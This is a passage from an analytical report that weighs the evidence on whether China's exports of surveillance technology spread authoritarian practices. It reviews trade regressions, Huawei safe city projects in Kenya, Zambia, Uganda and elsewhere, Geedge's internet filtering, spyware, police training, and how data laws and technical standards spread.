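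The averages also don't match the totals. Multiplied out, they give about 1,320 deals instead of 1,488. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version, reports averages that do add up: 20.9 deals for mature democracies, 1.9 of them from China, and 9.4 for the other group, 2.3 of them from China. The pattern is the same in both versions, so the error probably matters little.

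The abstract of the 2025 version states that autocracies and weak democracies are "more likely to import surveillance AI", but this is true only relative to their imports of other technologies. In the regression, they are less likely than mature democracies to import the other technologies, by 0.038, and their extra tendency to import AI is 0.033 (standard error 0.007). These figures nearly cancel, so after allowing for GDP and distance, a weak democracy or autocracy is about as likely as a mature democracy to buy surveillance AI from any given exporter.

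Chinese companies are 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a mature democracy, relative to their other advanced exports (0.222, with a standard error of 0.103). The same estimate for American companies is close to zero (−0.015, with a standard error of 0.077). None of China's other advanced exports shows this pattern. The Chinese estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 42 points. With controls for the buyer's legal system and religion, it stays the same but is no longer significant at the 5 per cent level.

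They also tested two innocent explanations for China's tilt away from mature democracies. One is that Chinese equipment comes with Chinese aid, but adding aid to the model barely changes the tilt (0.218). The other is that American companies have left these markets to China. Of the 23 American companies in the data, only IBM, Microsoft and Google have announced restrictions on such sales, the first in 2018. Before then, American sales leaned even more towards mature democracies, by 0.230, and China's tilt away from them was 0.166, with a standard error of 0.099.

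That last check may be unreliable. A separate table, which uses only the deals from Feldstein's bibliography, has the same Chinese estimates and standard errors to three decimal places in every column. Two different samples are very unlikely to match that closely, so one of the tables probably contains the wrong numbers.

Income is a more serious problem. The economists control for a country's total GDP but not for GDP per person, so their model can treat a small rich country and a large poor one as equivalent. They also replaced regime type with each of 167 other characteristics in turn. Countries with above-median income per person were less likely to buy AI from China (by 0.242), and populous countries were more likely to (by 0.215). Each of these characteristics predicts buying from China about as well as regime type does. Some of China's apparent preference for autocracies may therefore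 come from poor countries preferring cheap equipment.

Carter and Carter's *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* found a similar pattern in 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. The projects went disproportionately to countries that were populous, poorer or already receiving Chinese aid. Autocracies appeared to receive more, but the difference disappeared once the model included countries' other characteristics. About 90 per cent of the projects by value were in communications, so both papers could be right. Cheap phone networks appeal to almost any poor country, while facial recognition may appeal more to autocrats.

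### Purchases in years of unrest

If governments buy Chinese systems to control their populations, they should buy more when people are protesting. Beraja and colleagues tested this by comparing each country with itself from year to year. They measured unrest using GDELT, a database that sorts events in the world's news by type, and counted more than 18 million events.

Among weak democracies and autocracies, a one-standard-deviation increase in unrest raised the chance of a Chinese deal in the same year by 7 to 10 percentage points. The simplest version of the model gives an estimate of 0.073 (standard error 0.041), which is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Versions that control for each country's own trend, total trade and GDP give 0.094 to 0.097 (standard errors just under 0.05), which are narrowly significant at the 5 per cent level. Imports were not already rising two years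 before the unrest, and they were no higher in the two years after it.

The immediate response is a little surprising, because a city-wide camera system can take more than a year to plan and put out to tender. Perhaps unrest speeds up purchases that officials were already considering. The measure of unrest is also broad, covering assaults, investigations, sanctions and expressions of disapproval as well as protests. Brookings' *Dealing with demand for China's global surveillance exports* reports that many officials who adopt Chinese platforms hope to reduce violent crime, so some of the link between unrest and purchases could reflect ordinary violence.

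Mature democracies show no such rise. Their estimates run from −0.055 to −0.074, with standard errors of about 0.05. The confidence intervals stop at about 0.04, well short of the increase in the other group, so the data are precise enough to make an increase of that size unlikely. These countries also had unrest. GDELT records more of it for them on average (6,669 events against 5,289), although heavier news coverage may explain the difference. The test covers only Chinese sales, so mature democracies could still be buying surveillance systems from German or American companies after protests.

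The comparison with American sales to weak democracies and autocracies is less convincing. Beraja and colleagues report no rise in these sales in years of unrest and conclude that these governments want Chinese technology in particular. But most of the American estimates are around 0.23, larger than the Chinese ones, with standard errors of about 0.14. The notes to the two tables describe the outcome differently, so the sizes may not be comparable. It is safer to conclude that the data cannot show whether governments under pressure prefer Chinese suppliers or buy from whoever will sell.

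### Elections in the buying countries

The economists then examined whether elections got worse in countries that bought from China during unrest. They built an index from 27 yes-or-no questions in a database of national elections, such as whether the government harassed the opposition. They then compared each country's index around 2006 with its index around 2019.

Among 46 weak democracies and autocracies, a country's index fell by 0.556 (standard error 0.209) when it imported one standard deviation more Chinese AI in years of high unrest. That is a large drop, since the index's standard deviation across all countries is about 0.7. There was no matching decline among 45 mature democracies. The simplest estimate for them is slightly positive (0.091), and of the estimates with controls, some are positive and others negative.

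Two comparisons make the decline look less like a consequence of Chinese technology. When these governments bought from American companies during unrest, their elections deteriorated by about as much (0.671), although the standard error of 0.360 makes that estimate much less certain. Counting only smart city deals reduces the decline to 0.206, with a standard error of 0.240. This weakens the causal explanation because those are the deals in which the buyer is most clearly a government.

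Part of the difficulty lies in the index. Its measure of whether elections are fair shows no clear change. The falls are in the parts on election monitoring and peaceful elections, and the peaceful elections part includes a question about whether riots followed the vote. Because the model counts imports only in years of high unrest, unrest may affect both the import measure and the outcome. A control for total unrest reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The peaceful elections part also falls among mature democracies once the model includes controls, by between 0.109 and 0.482, though this fall isn't visible in the overall index. In the version with the most controls, however, their elections became fairer, so neither result deserves much weight.

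Beraja and colleagues suggest that the decline and the imports may be "joint outcomes of regimes' move towards greater political control", and do not present the decline as an effect of the imports. Their explanation fits the fact that purchases of Chinese weapons also rise in years of unrest, while Chinese investment in infrastructure does not. Some public accounts have been less careful. The New Zealand site interest.co.nz ran an opinion piece by Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman under a headline that attributed to them the conclusion that China's exports of facial recognition "are eroding democratic institutions".

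The paper's most striking figures are also its weakest evidence. Of the 21 weak democracies and autocracies that bought an above-median amount of Chinese AI during unrest, one (4.8 per cent) later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five (21.7 per cent) of the 23 that bought less.

The economists acknowledge that the sample is small but report no significance test, so the following calculation is not theirs. Suppose that six of the 44 countries were going to become democracies in any case, and that chance alone decided which of them were heavy importers. The probability that exactly one of the six would be a heavy importer is

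$$\frac{\binom{21}{1}\binom{23}{5}}{\binom{44}{6}} \approx 0.10$$

Fisher's exact test adds the probability of this split to the probabilities of all other splits that are no more likely, which here are those with none, five or six heavy importers. The total is about 0.19, so chance would produce a result at least this unusual about one time in five. The figure would be about 0.67 if one more heavy importer and one fewer light importer had become democracies, so the result is sensitive to small changes in the data. The test also doesn't account for the possibility that governments already opening up had less interest in buying surveillance systems.

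### What governments did with Huawei equipment

Sales figures cannot show how a government uses what it buys. Carter and Carter provide better evidence because they followed countries after Huawei's projects began. They used countries without Huawei projects to estimate what would have happened in each recipient without one, and fitted the estimate to at least five years before the project. They then compared the estimate with what did happen, using experts' ratings of internet filtering, internet shutdowns, social media monitoring, and arrests for online posts.

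In autocracies, all four worsened after a transfer of at least $1 million. Filtering rose by 0.399 (standard error 0.093), a little under a fifth of the gap between the average autocracy and the average democracy. General growth in internet access had no such effect, and neither did Chinese aid or weapons.

In democracies, Carter and Carter found no clear or consistent effect. Shutdowns and arrests fell slightly and filtering rose slightly, but none of these changes was statistically significant at the $1 million threshold. Social media monitoring may be an exception. Its estimate is 0.203, about half the figure for autocracies, but with a standard error of 0.135, the true effect could be zero or as large as in autocracies. Democracies with weaker courts, media and civil society were more likely to monitor social media or shut down the internet after a transfer.

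Most democracies seem to have adopted the equipment without adopting its original purpose, which is evidence that the two don't always spread together. But the ratings concern what governments do online, so they would not reflect a police force starting to search street footage for protesters.

### Missing deals and unequal ones

Beraja and colleagues rely on companies to announce their sales. They note that companies publicise sales even to governments with poor reputations, and they reproduce press releases about an American sale to Kuwait and a Chinese sale to Saudi Arabia. These two examples don't show how many sales went unannounced. Chinese contracts often require secrecy. Carter and Carter describe a contract for a safe city project in Mauritius that required the police to cite confidentiality when civil society groups asked about it.

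If Chinese companies conceal sales to autocracies, China's tilt towards autocracies is larger than it appears, and if American companies conceal such sales, the United States may have a tilt that the data miss. The economists repeated some of their comparisons without the United States and got similar results. This supports the finding that China leads other exporters, but it cannot test the contrast between Chinese and American customers.

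They also count every deal as one, whether it supplies a single building or a whole city. They know the price of only about 5 per cent of the deals. The median price among those is $22.5 million for Chinese sales and $21.5 million for the rest, which is some evidence that Chinese deals are similar in value to the others.

Huawei's projects show how much one large recipient can affect whether China appears to equip mainly autocracies. The median project was worth $1.2 million, but Indonesia alone received $391 million. Measured by value, about 55 per cent of Huawei's transfers went to democracies. Without Indonesia, nearly 70 per cent went to autocracies.

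### After 2021

The list of deals stops in 2021, and nobody appears to have repeated the analysis with later deals. More recent figures measure other things. The Associated Press reports that Chinese companies supply surveillance technology to at least 150 countries, which indicates how widely they sell, but not how much they sell or how their market share compares with that of American or European companies.

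Researchers have also studied contacts between police forces. The Strauss Center's *China's Authoritarian Exports* (2025) examines surveillance technology alongside other methods of political control that China provides to foreign governments. A related study, which the center announced in June 2026, found that China had signed at least 205 police and security agreements with more than 74 countries since 2006. Such agreements could spread ideas about policing as well as equipment, but they do not show what the police learned or whether anyone bought surveillance technology.

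## Why governments buy Chinese surveillance systems

Individual deals are more informative than sales figures about why governments buy from China and what happens to the equipment. Kenya's safe city project is an especially useful example because it is old enough to have gone through every stage, including breakdowns.

### Nairobi's cameras, from Westgate to 2026

In 2012, the Kenyan government gave a Chinese company, Nanjing Les Information Technology, a contract worth about $3.8 million for cameras in Nairobi's city centre, according to DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023), which Bulelani Jili wrote for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. In September 2013, gunmen from the Somali Islamist group al-Shabaab killed 67 people at the city's Westgate shopping centre. After the attack, the government could easily justify a far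 larger system. Politicians were under extreme pressure to find solutions, according to the online magazine Coda Story, and digital surveillance became a national priority.

Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE, had already built Kenya's national fibre-optic network. Huawei, which sells video systems, also helped the government decide what its police were missing. It studied the police's equipment with Safaricom, Kenya's leading mobile operator, and by Huawei's own account found that their radio system could carry voice and short messages but no video.

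The loan came from the Export-Import Bank of China, a state bank that finances Chinese exports on easier terms than commercial lenders offer. Jili (2026) argues in *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short* that the rush to arrange the loan weakened competition and transparency. Such loans often restrict the choice of supplier, so the borrower can't use the money to hire a cheaper or better bidder from elsewhere. In an example from Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026), a $250 million loan might require the borrower to buy cameras from Hikvision and a command centre from Huawei or ZTE.

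Kenya's 2014 surveillance system had 1,800 high-definition cameras, 200 traffic cameras and a command centre serving 195 police stations, according to *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 4 of 6)* by EPIC, an American privacy group. A police officer and a Huawei manager cited in Francois's *Huawei’s surveillance tech in Kenya* (2020) say officers used the system to direct first responders and trace the attackers' vehicle when al-Shabaab attacked a Nairobi hotel in January 2019. Francois also recounts a 2016 newspaper report that an auctioneer had conspired with a senior traffic officer at the command centre to find loan defaulters and seize their property. Kenya had no data protection law until late 2019.

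The maintenance contract ran out that same year, and builders of a new expressway later cut the fibre-optic cables. The consequences came out at the inquest into the death of Rex Masai, a 29-year-old shot during protests against new taxes in June 2024. *Rex Masai inquest exposes Nairobi's crippled CCTV network* (Gitonga, 2026) reports that a police technical officer testified that the share of working cameras had fallen from about 80 to about 20 per cent and that there were no technicians to repair the broken ones. The camera on the street where Masai died was offline, and police had no footage of the protests. The officer denied that anyone had switched cameras off for the demonstrations.

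Ten months earlier, the interior minister had told the Senate that the system covered Nairobi and Mombasa extensively, with 1,899 surveillance cameras, according to *Nairobi and Mombasa street cameras in good condition, Murkomen says* (Nyarangi, 2025). The technical officer's testimony is more specific and probably more reliable, although a police force under investigation for a shooting may also benefit from a lack of footage.

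*Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, a 2019 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicted that high replacement costs would lock customers in. But Nairobi's police came to depend on their supplier because they could not repair the system themselves. The state also did not need the cameras to target Kenya's Gen Z protesters, as Amnesty International's *Authorities weaponized social media and digital tools to suppress Gen Z protests* (2025) describes online threats, smear campaigns and surveillance used against them.

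*Big Brother is Watching as Kenya Joins the CCTV Surveillance Club* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government announced new cameras for Nairobi and five other towns. Three of the five towns had already appeared in a draft budget statement for 2019. According to Mwakilishi, a Kenyan news site, the new system is supposed to match faces in the footage with photographs in national identity records. The minister conceded that Kenya has no database for this yet. Huawei had promised facial recognition with its platform after Westgate, but after twelve years the police still could not use the platform to look up an unknown face in national records.

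### Chinese credit and local demand

Sheena Greitens, a political scientist, divided the explanations for Chinese surveillance deals into "push" factors from China and "pull" factors in the buying country. Her report for Brookings found Chinese safe city platforms in at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019. She counted only systems that combined several sources of data for a command centre, so a city with only Hikvision cameras did not qualify. Platforms were more likely in countries with high crime rates and in countries of strategic importance to China.

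Greitens found that how democratic a country was made little difference to whether it had a Chinese surveillance platform. This doesn't contradict the trade data, in which China's exports tilt towards weak democracies and autocracies, because Greitens recorded only whether a country had any such platform, and France and Germany did.

Some of the evidence for a Chinese push is weak. One report that Greitens cites noted that over half of the countries with Chinese AI surveillance had joined the Belt and Road Initiative, China's infrastructure programme. But most of the world's countries had joined it by then.

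A deal in the Philippines is better evidence. During Xi Jinping's state visit in November 2018, the two governments signed 29 agreements, including one for a 12,000-camera system from Huawei and a Chinese construction company. China's Export-Import Bank was to lend 94 per cent of the cost, or 19.11 billion of 20.31 billion pesos. Philippine officials had their own reasons to want the system, and the contract set a target of cutting crime by 15 per cent. Legislators objected that Chinese intelligence law could force Huawei to hand over data and asked whether the project complied with Philippine cybersecurity rules. The interior secretary replied that Filipinos would manage the project and all its data.

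Jili puts more weight on demand, arguing that governments buy Chinese systems because they look like quick, affordable answers to crime, terrorism and weak policing, and because cameras show the public that the state is doing something. Greitens adds that the buyer is often a mayor or provincial governor who wants results before the next election, and that a closed, ready-made Chinese system is quicker to get running than the open systems American officials recommend.

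Domestic demand seems to explain why governments buy cameras, while credit does more to explain how large the systems are and who supplies them. Kenya fits this pattern well, since it ordered its first cameras the year before the 2013 attack on Nairobi's Westgate mall. But it ordered those from a Chinese company too, so we can't tell from Kenya what a government would have done without China.

### Zambia, Uganda, Serbia and Malta

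Zambia's project slowed when the money ran short. In March 2015, President Edgar Lungu's government signed a loan with the same Chinese bank for Smart Zambia, a programme of data centres, broadband, online government services and some surveillance, with Huawei as the main contractor. For *Zambian Bureaucratic Practices in Chinese-Financed Digital Projects*, Li (2026) interviewed officials over several years and found that the procurement authority became involved only after the government had signed the contract. Some officials believed Huawei's prices were inflated, citing an email system that cost nearly $2.5 million for 12,000 users. They did not object formally because the president wanted the project.

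By 2019–20 the surveillance part of the project had stalled in a few pilot zones. Zambia defaulted on its debts in 2020, Lungu lost the 2021 election, and the new government cancelled what remained of the second phase. Officials had advised it that expanding surveillance in the capital would be politically risky and financially questionable. Li found that the earlier reservations were about cost, debt and procurement, and that officials did not object to the technology in principle. The project's failure is therefore not evidence of a norm against mass surveillance. It shows that a government can get out of such a deal, though Zambia risked annoying a lender whose help it needed with its debts.

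The most serious reports of political misuse concern Uganda, whose police spent $126 million on Huawei cameras. In an April 2026 CIVICUS interview, *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent*, the digital rights researcher Wairagala Wakabi says the authorities use facial recognition to identify activists, opposition leaders and protesters, and keep monitoring them after protests end. Wakabi co-edited a study of 11 African countries, including Kenya, Uganda and Zambia, and says none of them has laws that can protect people's rights against these systems.

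In August 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents by getting into phones and social media accounts. Huawei denied it, and the newspaper found no evidence that executives in China had known about or approved the work. The story is evidence about what a vendor's local staff may do for a client, but it is weak evidence about street cameras. Gagliardone (2020), in *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*, points out that some fears about Chinese systems rest on documented abuse and others on assumptions. Uganda's government was also arresting its opponents long before it bought the cameras, which gave it a better tool for doing so.

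Buyers in Europe faced more legal obstacles. In Serbia, Huawei supplied a safe city system for Belgrade. Civil society groups questioned whether its video surveillance complied with the country's data protection and privacy laws, but the interior ministry defended the project. Of the buyers discussed here, Malta most resembles Britain or Germany. It set up a company called Safe City Malta to work with Huawei. Citizens objected to facial recognition, and American officials warned that the data could end up in Beijing. The project's director then promised that Huawei would not operate the equipment or have direct access to it, even for technical support, and that all data would stay in Malta under a retention policy. One would expect such promises from officials who still feel bound by a norm against mass surveillance.

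Huawei rejects American claims that it can secretly enter its customers' networks, and Brookings notes that the US government had not released evidence of how often such access had been observed. Huawei also says customers are responsible for misuse. One of its managers told Francois that Kenya's police service is responsible for operating the system in line with national laws. That is reasonable where the laws are strong, but Kenya had no data protection law for the system's first five years.

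### Do the systems reduce crime?

Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46 per cent between 2014 and 2015 in the parts of Kenya its system covered. CSIS compared this with police figures, which showed a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa. In 2017, Nairobi had 7,434 reported crimes, about 10 per cent more than the 6,732 reported in 2014. This increase doesn't prove the cameras failed, because the city was growing and people may have become more willing to report crimes. A fair test would compare districts that got cameras with similar districts that didn't.

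CSIS found a presentation in which Huawei claimed that citizen satisfaction in an unnamed "XX Safe City" had risen from 60.2 to 98.3 per cent, without giving dates or sources.

In 2020, Greitens described rigorous evidence on the effects of these platforms outside China as "thin to nonexistent", and it has hardly improved since. Tony Roberts, who worked on the same study of 11 African countries as Wakabi, told ADF Magazine, a publication of the US military's Africa Command, that the researchers had not seen any of those governments try to measure whether the systems work. The 11 governments have spent at least $2 billion on them in total. Mauritius has spent $456 million, or around $350 per resident, while Kenya has spent $219 million, or about $4 per resident.

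This is a problem for the idea that governments buy because they have learned from success elsewhere. A mayor who believes Huawei's 46 per cent figure has still learned from elsewhere, though through the company's advertising. But Kenya's government has its own results and is expanding its system anyway. Jili's point about visible action better explains this decision. Ministers get credit as soon as they announce cameras, and people check the crime figures much later, if at all.

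Governments that want fewer protests have better evidence for buying Chinese surveillance systems than governments that want less crime. Beraja and colleagues found that police AI reduced unrest in China, but no study of comparable quality shows that a Chinese safe city system reduced crime abroad.

### Geedge Networks and internet filtering

Street cameras have many uses, but Geedge Networks designs its products mainly to control what people do online. Fang Binxing, who helped design China's national internet filter, the Great Firewall, co-founded the company in 2018. In September 2025, hackers released more than 100,000 of its internal documents.

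Geedge's main product inspects internet traffic passing through a country's networks, monitors mobile subscribers in real time, and recognises and blocks tools for getting around censorship. The leaked files include deployment plans for Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and one unnamed country, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes anti-censorship software. Geedge wrote different blocking rules for each client. Its employees in China manage the systems remotely, and Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports that Geedge shared data on the clients' internet users with students at a Chinese research laboratory. Huawei assured Malta of the opposite arrangement.

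The filters also seem to work. Independent measurements in Myanmar showed that Psiphon, a popular tool for evading censorship, was barely usable between June 2024 and March 2025. A neighbouring government could see that result and want the same, and it would have better evidence to learn from than the crime figures provide.

Even here, governments often had the same purpose before they bought the Chinese product. Pakistan already had a national filtering system from the Canadian company Sandvine, which left in 2023. Geedge took over and reportedly reused some of Sandvine's hardware, as Lantern describes. European companies also had dealings with Geedge. *China exports censorship tech to authoritarian regimes* (2025), a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reports that one of them, the French group Thales, told journalists that Geedge's software did not depend on its product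 and that it had nothing to do with the surveillance functions. None of the four named clients is a mature democracy, so the leak is evidence of influence among autocracies, not on democracies.

### Spyware from Israel and the West

Jili argues that many governments see American warnings about Chinese technology as selective, because Western and Israeli companies have sold intrusive tools for years. *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (Institute of Development Studies, 2023) found that surveillance suppliers to Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia included companies from the United States, Britain, the European Union and Israel as well as China. Feldstein, Ferreyra and Krivokapić also note in *The Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* that companies in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies, sell AI surveillance to every kind of regime.

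The best-known product is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group. It takes over a phone, copies its messages and can switch on its microphone. NSO says it sells only to government agencies for fighting crime and terrorism, so, like Huawei, it leaves the customer responsible for choosing targets. Israel's defence ministry licenses the exports.

Unlike a safe city, whose cameras record everyone who walks past, spyware targets chosen individuals and doesn't need a nine-figure loan from a state bank. For a journalist or an opposition politician, though, Pegasus is far more intrusive than a camera. Officials in Mexico, Poland and Hungary have acknowledged that their governments bought it. All three countries had competitive elections and bought one of the most invasive surveillance tools on the market from a company in another democracy, so China's example isn't needed to explain the purchases.

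### What police training might spread

If China is exporting a view of what police should do, training courses are a more likely channel than camera contracts. In *China's Foreign Police Training*, Greitens, Kardon and Waltz (2025) documented 863 courses that Chinese state bodies gave to police and security forces from 138 countries between 2000 and 2025. The annual number rose from 14 in 2010 to 138 in 2019, then fell sharply during the pandemic, and public records show only a partial recovery since. The count excludes courses run by companies such as Huawei.

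China's government is open about wanting influence. A 2019 conference of public security leaders called for training foreign police "with Chinese characteristics" and "telling the story of Safe China". Chinese police scholars write that such work exports the country's ideas about law enforcement. This is how a norm entrepreneur behaves, a role that Greitens and colleagues list among Beijing's aims. Much of the training covers ordinary subjects such as drug investigations, but some goes to forces that protect a ruler, such as the presidential guard of the Central African Republic.

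The dataset records who attended but not what they did afterwards. In 2018, South African parliamentarians visited police bureaus in Shanghai to learn about digital policing, according to EPIC's *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 5 of 6)*. The visit shows contact and an intention to study China's methods, which is more than most cases offer, but it doesn't show that South Africa changed a law or a police practice as a result. Botswana's government bought Huawei's safe city technology before it signed a law enforcement agreement with Beijing.

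The cases strongly favor the weaker claim, that Chinese exports make surveillance tools cheaper and more available. They give much less support to the stronger claim, that buyers also adopt Chinese purposes. Kenya and the Philippines bought systems for purposes they already had, and Uganda's government had long pursued its opponents. Geedge's clients come closest to adopting a Chinese purpose along with the product, but at least one of them was already filtering the internet. In Malta, officials promised more safeguards because of the Chinese connection.

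Police in mature democracies have had little exposure to Chinese training. The courses that officers from Australia and Western Europe attended were fairly superficial, and many were about language. Costa Rica, a long-established democracy, may be a better place to look for influence. The Strauss Center reports that China has built a police training facility there. A useful study would compare what the facility's graduates and other Costa Rican officers consider acceptable.

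## Copying of data laws and technical standards

A government can copy Chinese rules without buying Chinese cameras. Rules are easier to study than training courses because most are published with a date and anyone can compare their wording.

### The Beijing Effect

European data law spreads partly through companies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers Europeans' personal data wherever a company processes it, and fines can reach 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. A company that must obey it in Europe may find it simplest to obey it everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels Effect.

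*The Beijing Effect* (Erie and Streinz, 2021) explains that Chinese data law doesn't spread this way because foreign companies try to confine it to China. Its central requirement is data localisation, or keeping data inside the country. Under the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, operators of important networks must store personal information in mainland China, in data centres that Chinese entities control. Apple handed its Chinese users' iCloud accounts to a Chinese partner for this reason.

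Chinese censorship sometimes affects users outside China. In 2020, Chinese authorities told the American video company Zoom to stop four online meetings commemorating the Tiananmen Square protests. Zoom closed the meetings that people in mainland China seemed to have joined, and closed the accounts of hosts in Hong Kong and the United States. It later apologised and promised to develop a way of blocking individual users by location, so that Chinese restrictions would apply only in China.

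Erie and Streinz use "Beijing Effect" for a different process, which combines a push from China with a pull from the countries that adopt its ideas. On the push side, Beijing promotes "data sovereignty", the principle that a government may control data within its territory and across its borders. It does so at the United Nations and at its own World Internet Conference, where official attendance grew from 100 in 2014 to 1,500 in 2019. Chinese companies also propose technical standards and build networks abroad. On the pull side, many governments want affordable networks and control over what passes through them. They take China's growth as a sign that such control need not hold back a digital economy.

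Erie and Streinz think the pull matters more. They say that governments "emulate" China, but as this report uses the terms, a government persuaded by China's growth is learning, even if it has misread the reasons for that growth.

They reject the simpler thesis that China exports its whole system, because no other country can import the one-party state and particular history that produced it. The thesis also treats non-democratic governments as interchangeable and the receiving country as passive. They add that data sovereignty is mostly an illusion for a poor country whose networks come from Chinese companies, since those companies answer to the Chinese Communist Party to varying degrees.

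The plainest example of legal borrowing in *Understanding China's Growing Influence in Global Data Governance* is Vietnam. The essay reports that Vietnam drew on China's Cybersecurity Law despite belonging to the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that limits data localisation. RCEP, the Asian trade agreement that China signed in 2020, lets each member judge for itself which data restrictions it needs.

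A data localisation rule in a democracy is weak evidence of Chinese influence, because many kinds of government want more control over data. The EU restricts transfers of personal data to countries whose protection it considers inadequate, which leads some companies to keep the data in Europe. It does this to protect privacy, including from American intelligence agencies.

### What Chinese texts promise

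China's overseas technology projects are called the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of its Belt and Road infrastructure programme. For *Discourse and Norms along China's Digital Silk Road*, Carrozza (2025) studied how a wide range of Chinese-language texts describe it. She found that official writing presents the projects as a way to connect countries and to promote cyber sovereignty and a Chinese approach to digital government, in contrast with Western models. She concludes that the Digital Silk Road may help authoritarian governments, but that it also serves a broader ambition by making poorer countries dependent on Chinese technology. According to International Relations Review's *Shaping Cyberspace* (2025), she argues that such language gives Beijing both "the right to speak" and the "power to be heard".

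This is good evidence that China acts as a norm entrepreneur, at least in what it writes, but Chinese texts cannot show whether foreign officials were persuaded. *Emerging illiberal norms* (2021) describes a similar pattern in rules on internet content, where Russia and China first build regional coalitions and then take their proposals to international organisations. *Shaping the Digital Architecture* (Marsh, Bruni and Carrozza, 2023) describes a contest over digital norms in Southeast Asia that involves local governments, businesses and civil society as well as China, the United States and the EU.

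The texts may also make the Digital Silk Road look more coherent than it is. *The digital silk road between national rhetoric and provincial ambitions* notes that the programme has been called a slogan rather than a policy, and that most scholars have not tried to define its scope. A province that wants money for a data centre has a strong incentive to use the term in its application.

### From Lahore's cameras to Pakistan's laws

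Erie and Streinz tested their theory in Pakistan, with interviews between 2017 and 2020. In 2016, Huawei won an $84.7 million contract for a safe city system in Lahore, with about 10,000 cameras. The camera cabinets later turned out to contain undisclosed WiFi transmitters. The military and intelligence services began using networks meant for police and traffic control. The safe city systems also connect to the national identity database, and in one case the authorities identified a couple being intimate in a car.

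Pakistani law did little to limit any of this. The Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act, also from 2016, lets the telecommunications regulator block content for the "glory of Islam" or the country's security. Internet providers must keep users' data for at least a year. A 2018 draft of a privacy law exempted government bodies outright. The 2020 draft dropped that exemption but waived the consent requirement for anyone carrying out a function under any law, which would cover most of what a government does.

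The dates don't fit the idea that Pakistan imported a Chinese system first as hardware and then as law. The cybercrime law passed in the same year as the Lahore contract, and a 1996 act had already authorised the government to monitor communications. A civil society worker in Lahore gave a domestic explanation for the weak privacy bill, telling Erie and Streinz that the state holds most of the data on citizens and does not want to be accountable for it.

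The best evidence of Chinese influence comes from a 2012 case about blasphemous material online, which predates the cameras. A Lahore court suggested that the government legislate along lines already adopted by "other Islamic countries in addition to China". Officials rarely cite China so openly, but the court wanted to use China's method for Pakistan's own purpose.

That year the government also invited bids for a national internet filter. Activists shamed five leading technology companies into refusing to supply it. Two Chinese companies and a Canadian one stayed silent, and the Canadian company eventually provided a modified version. According to Erie and Streinz, the campaign made the "China model" look unattractive to Pakistanis. The effect did not last among officials, since the Chinese company Geedge later took over the country's filtering.

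Erie and Streinz conclude that Pakistan and China think alike about data and that Chinese infrastructure makes it easier for Pakistan to act on those ideas. This supports the weak claim more than the strong one. Brazil considered similar equipment under a different legal tradition. A São Paulo court suspended plans for facial recognition cameras in the city's metro in February 2020, citing the country's EU-inspired privacy law, which had not yet come into force. Huawei had been expected to bid. The state's governor vetoed a bill for such cameras the following year.

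### China's debt to European privacy law

China borrowed from the GDPR too. *Adaptive Sovereignty* (Su and Zhang, 2025), which analysed central Chinese legislation from 2016 to 2024, reports that scholars widely see the GDPR as an inspiration for China's data protection laws. The main one, the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, can apply to organisations abroad, as the GDPR can. It also lets companies send data out of the country under a standard contract, although they must notify the internet regulator when they sign one. More recent rules require a government security assessment for fewer transfers, partly because the earlier rules deterred foreign investors.

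China adopted many of Europe's limits on how companies use data but left the state's own surveillance powers broad. Its approach still centers on national security, whereas the EU treats privacy as a fundamental right.

This borrowing makes influence harder to trace. If another country passes a privacy law with standard contracts and a wide security exception, the contracts could have come directly from the EU or through China. The security exception might be the government's own idea. A researcher would have to look for details found only in the Chinese version, such as the duty to notify the regulator.

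Su and Zhang want to extend the concept of the Beijing Effect to cover China's legislation as well as its infrastructure. They show that the legislation has become more detailed and more flexible, which may make it a better model. But all their evidence comes from Chinese law, so it cannot show that any other country has followed the model.

### How a technical standard can carry a norm

A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets equipment from different makers work together. Most standards have no political content. Under China's economic plan with Pakistan, for example, Pakistan would adopt a Chinese standard for digital television, which would mainly help Chinese companies sell televisions and transmitters.

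Some standards reflect a view of what a state may do. Suppose a standard for city cameras defines the record of each passer-by as a face image, a time, a place and a national identity number, and requires systems to keep these records for 90 days. A town that only wants to count pedestrians buys cameras that meet the standard. Its system now has a field for everyone's identity number, and deleting the records sooner means paying for a special version, though the town council never debated either point. Erie and Streinz note that such choices can spread without an international agreement, because a company that exports its equipment also exports the standards built into it.

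Democracies have also built surveillance into their networks. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, an American law passed in 1994, requires telephone companies to build systems that the authorities can tap with legal authorisation. Engineers can also write standards that make surveillance harder. In 2014, after Snowden's disclosures, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic protocols, declared pervasive monitoring an attack that its designs should resist.

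### Facial recognition at the ITU

Chinese surveillance companies have taken their proposals mainly to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. A company or government submits a text to one of the ITU's study groups. If the group accepts the work, members revise the draft over several meetings and then approve it as a "Recommendation". A Recommendation is not binding until a government puts it into a law or a contract.

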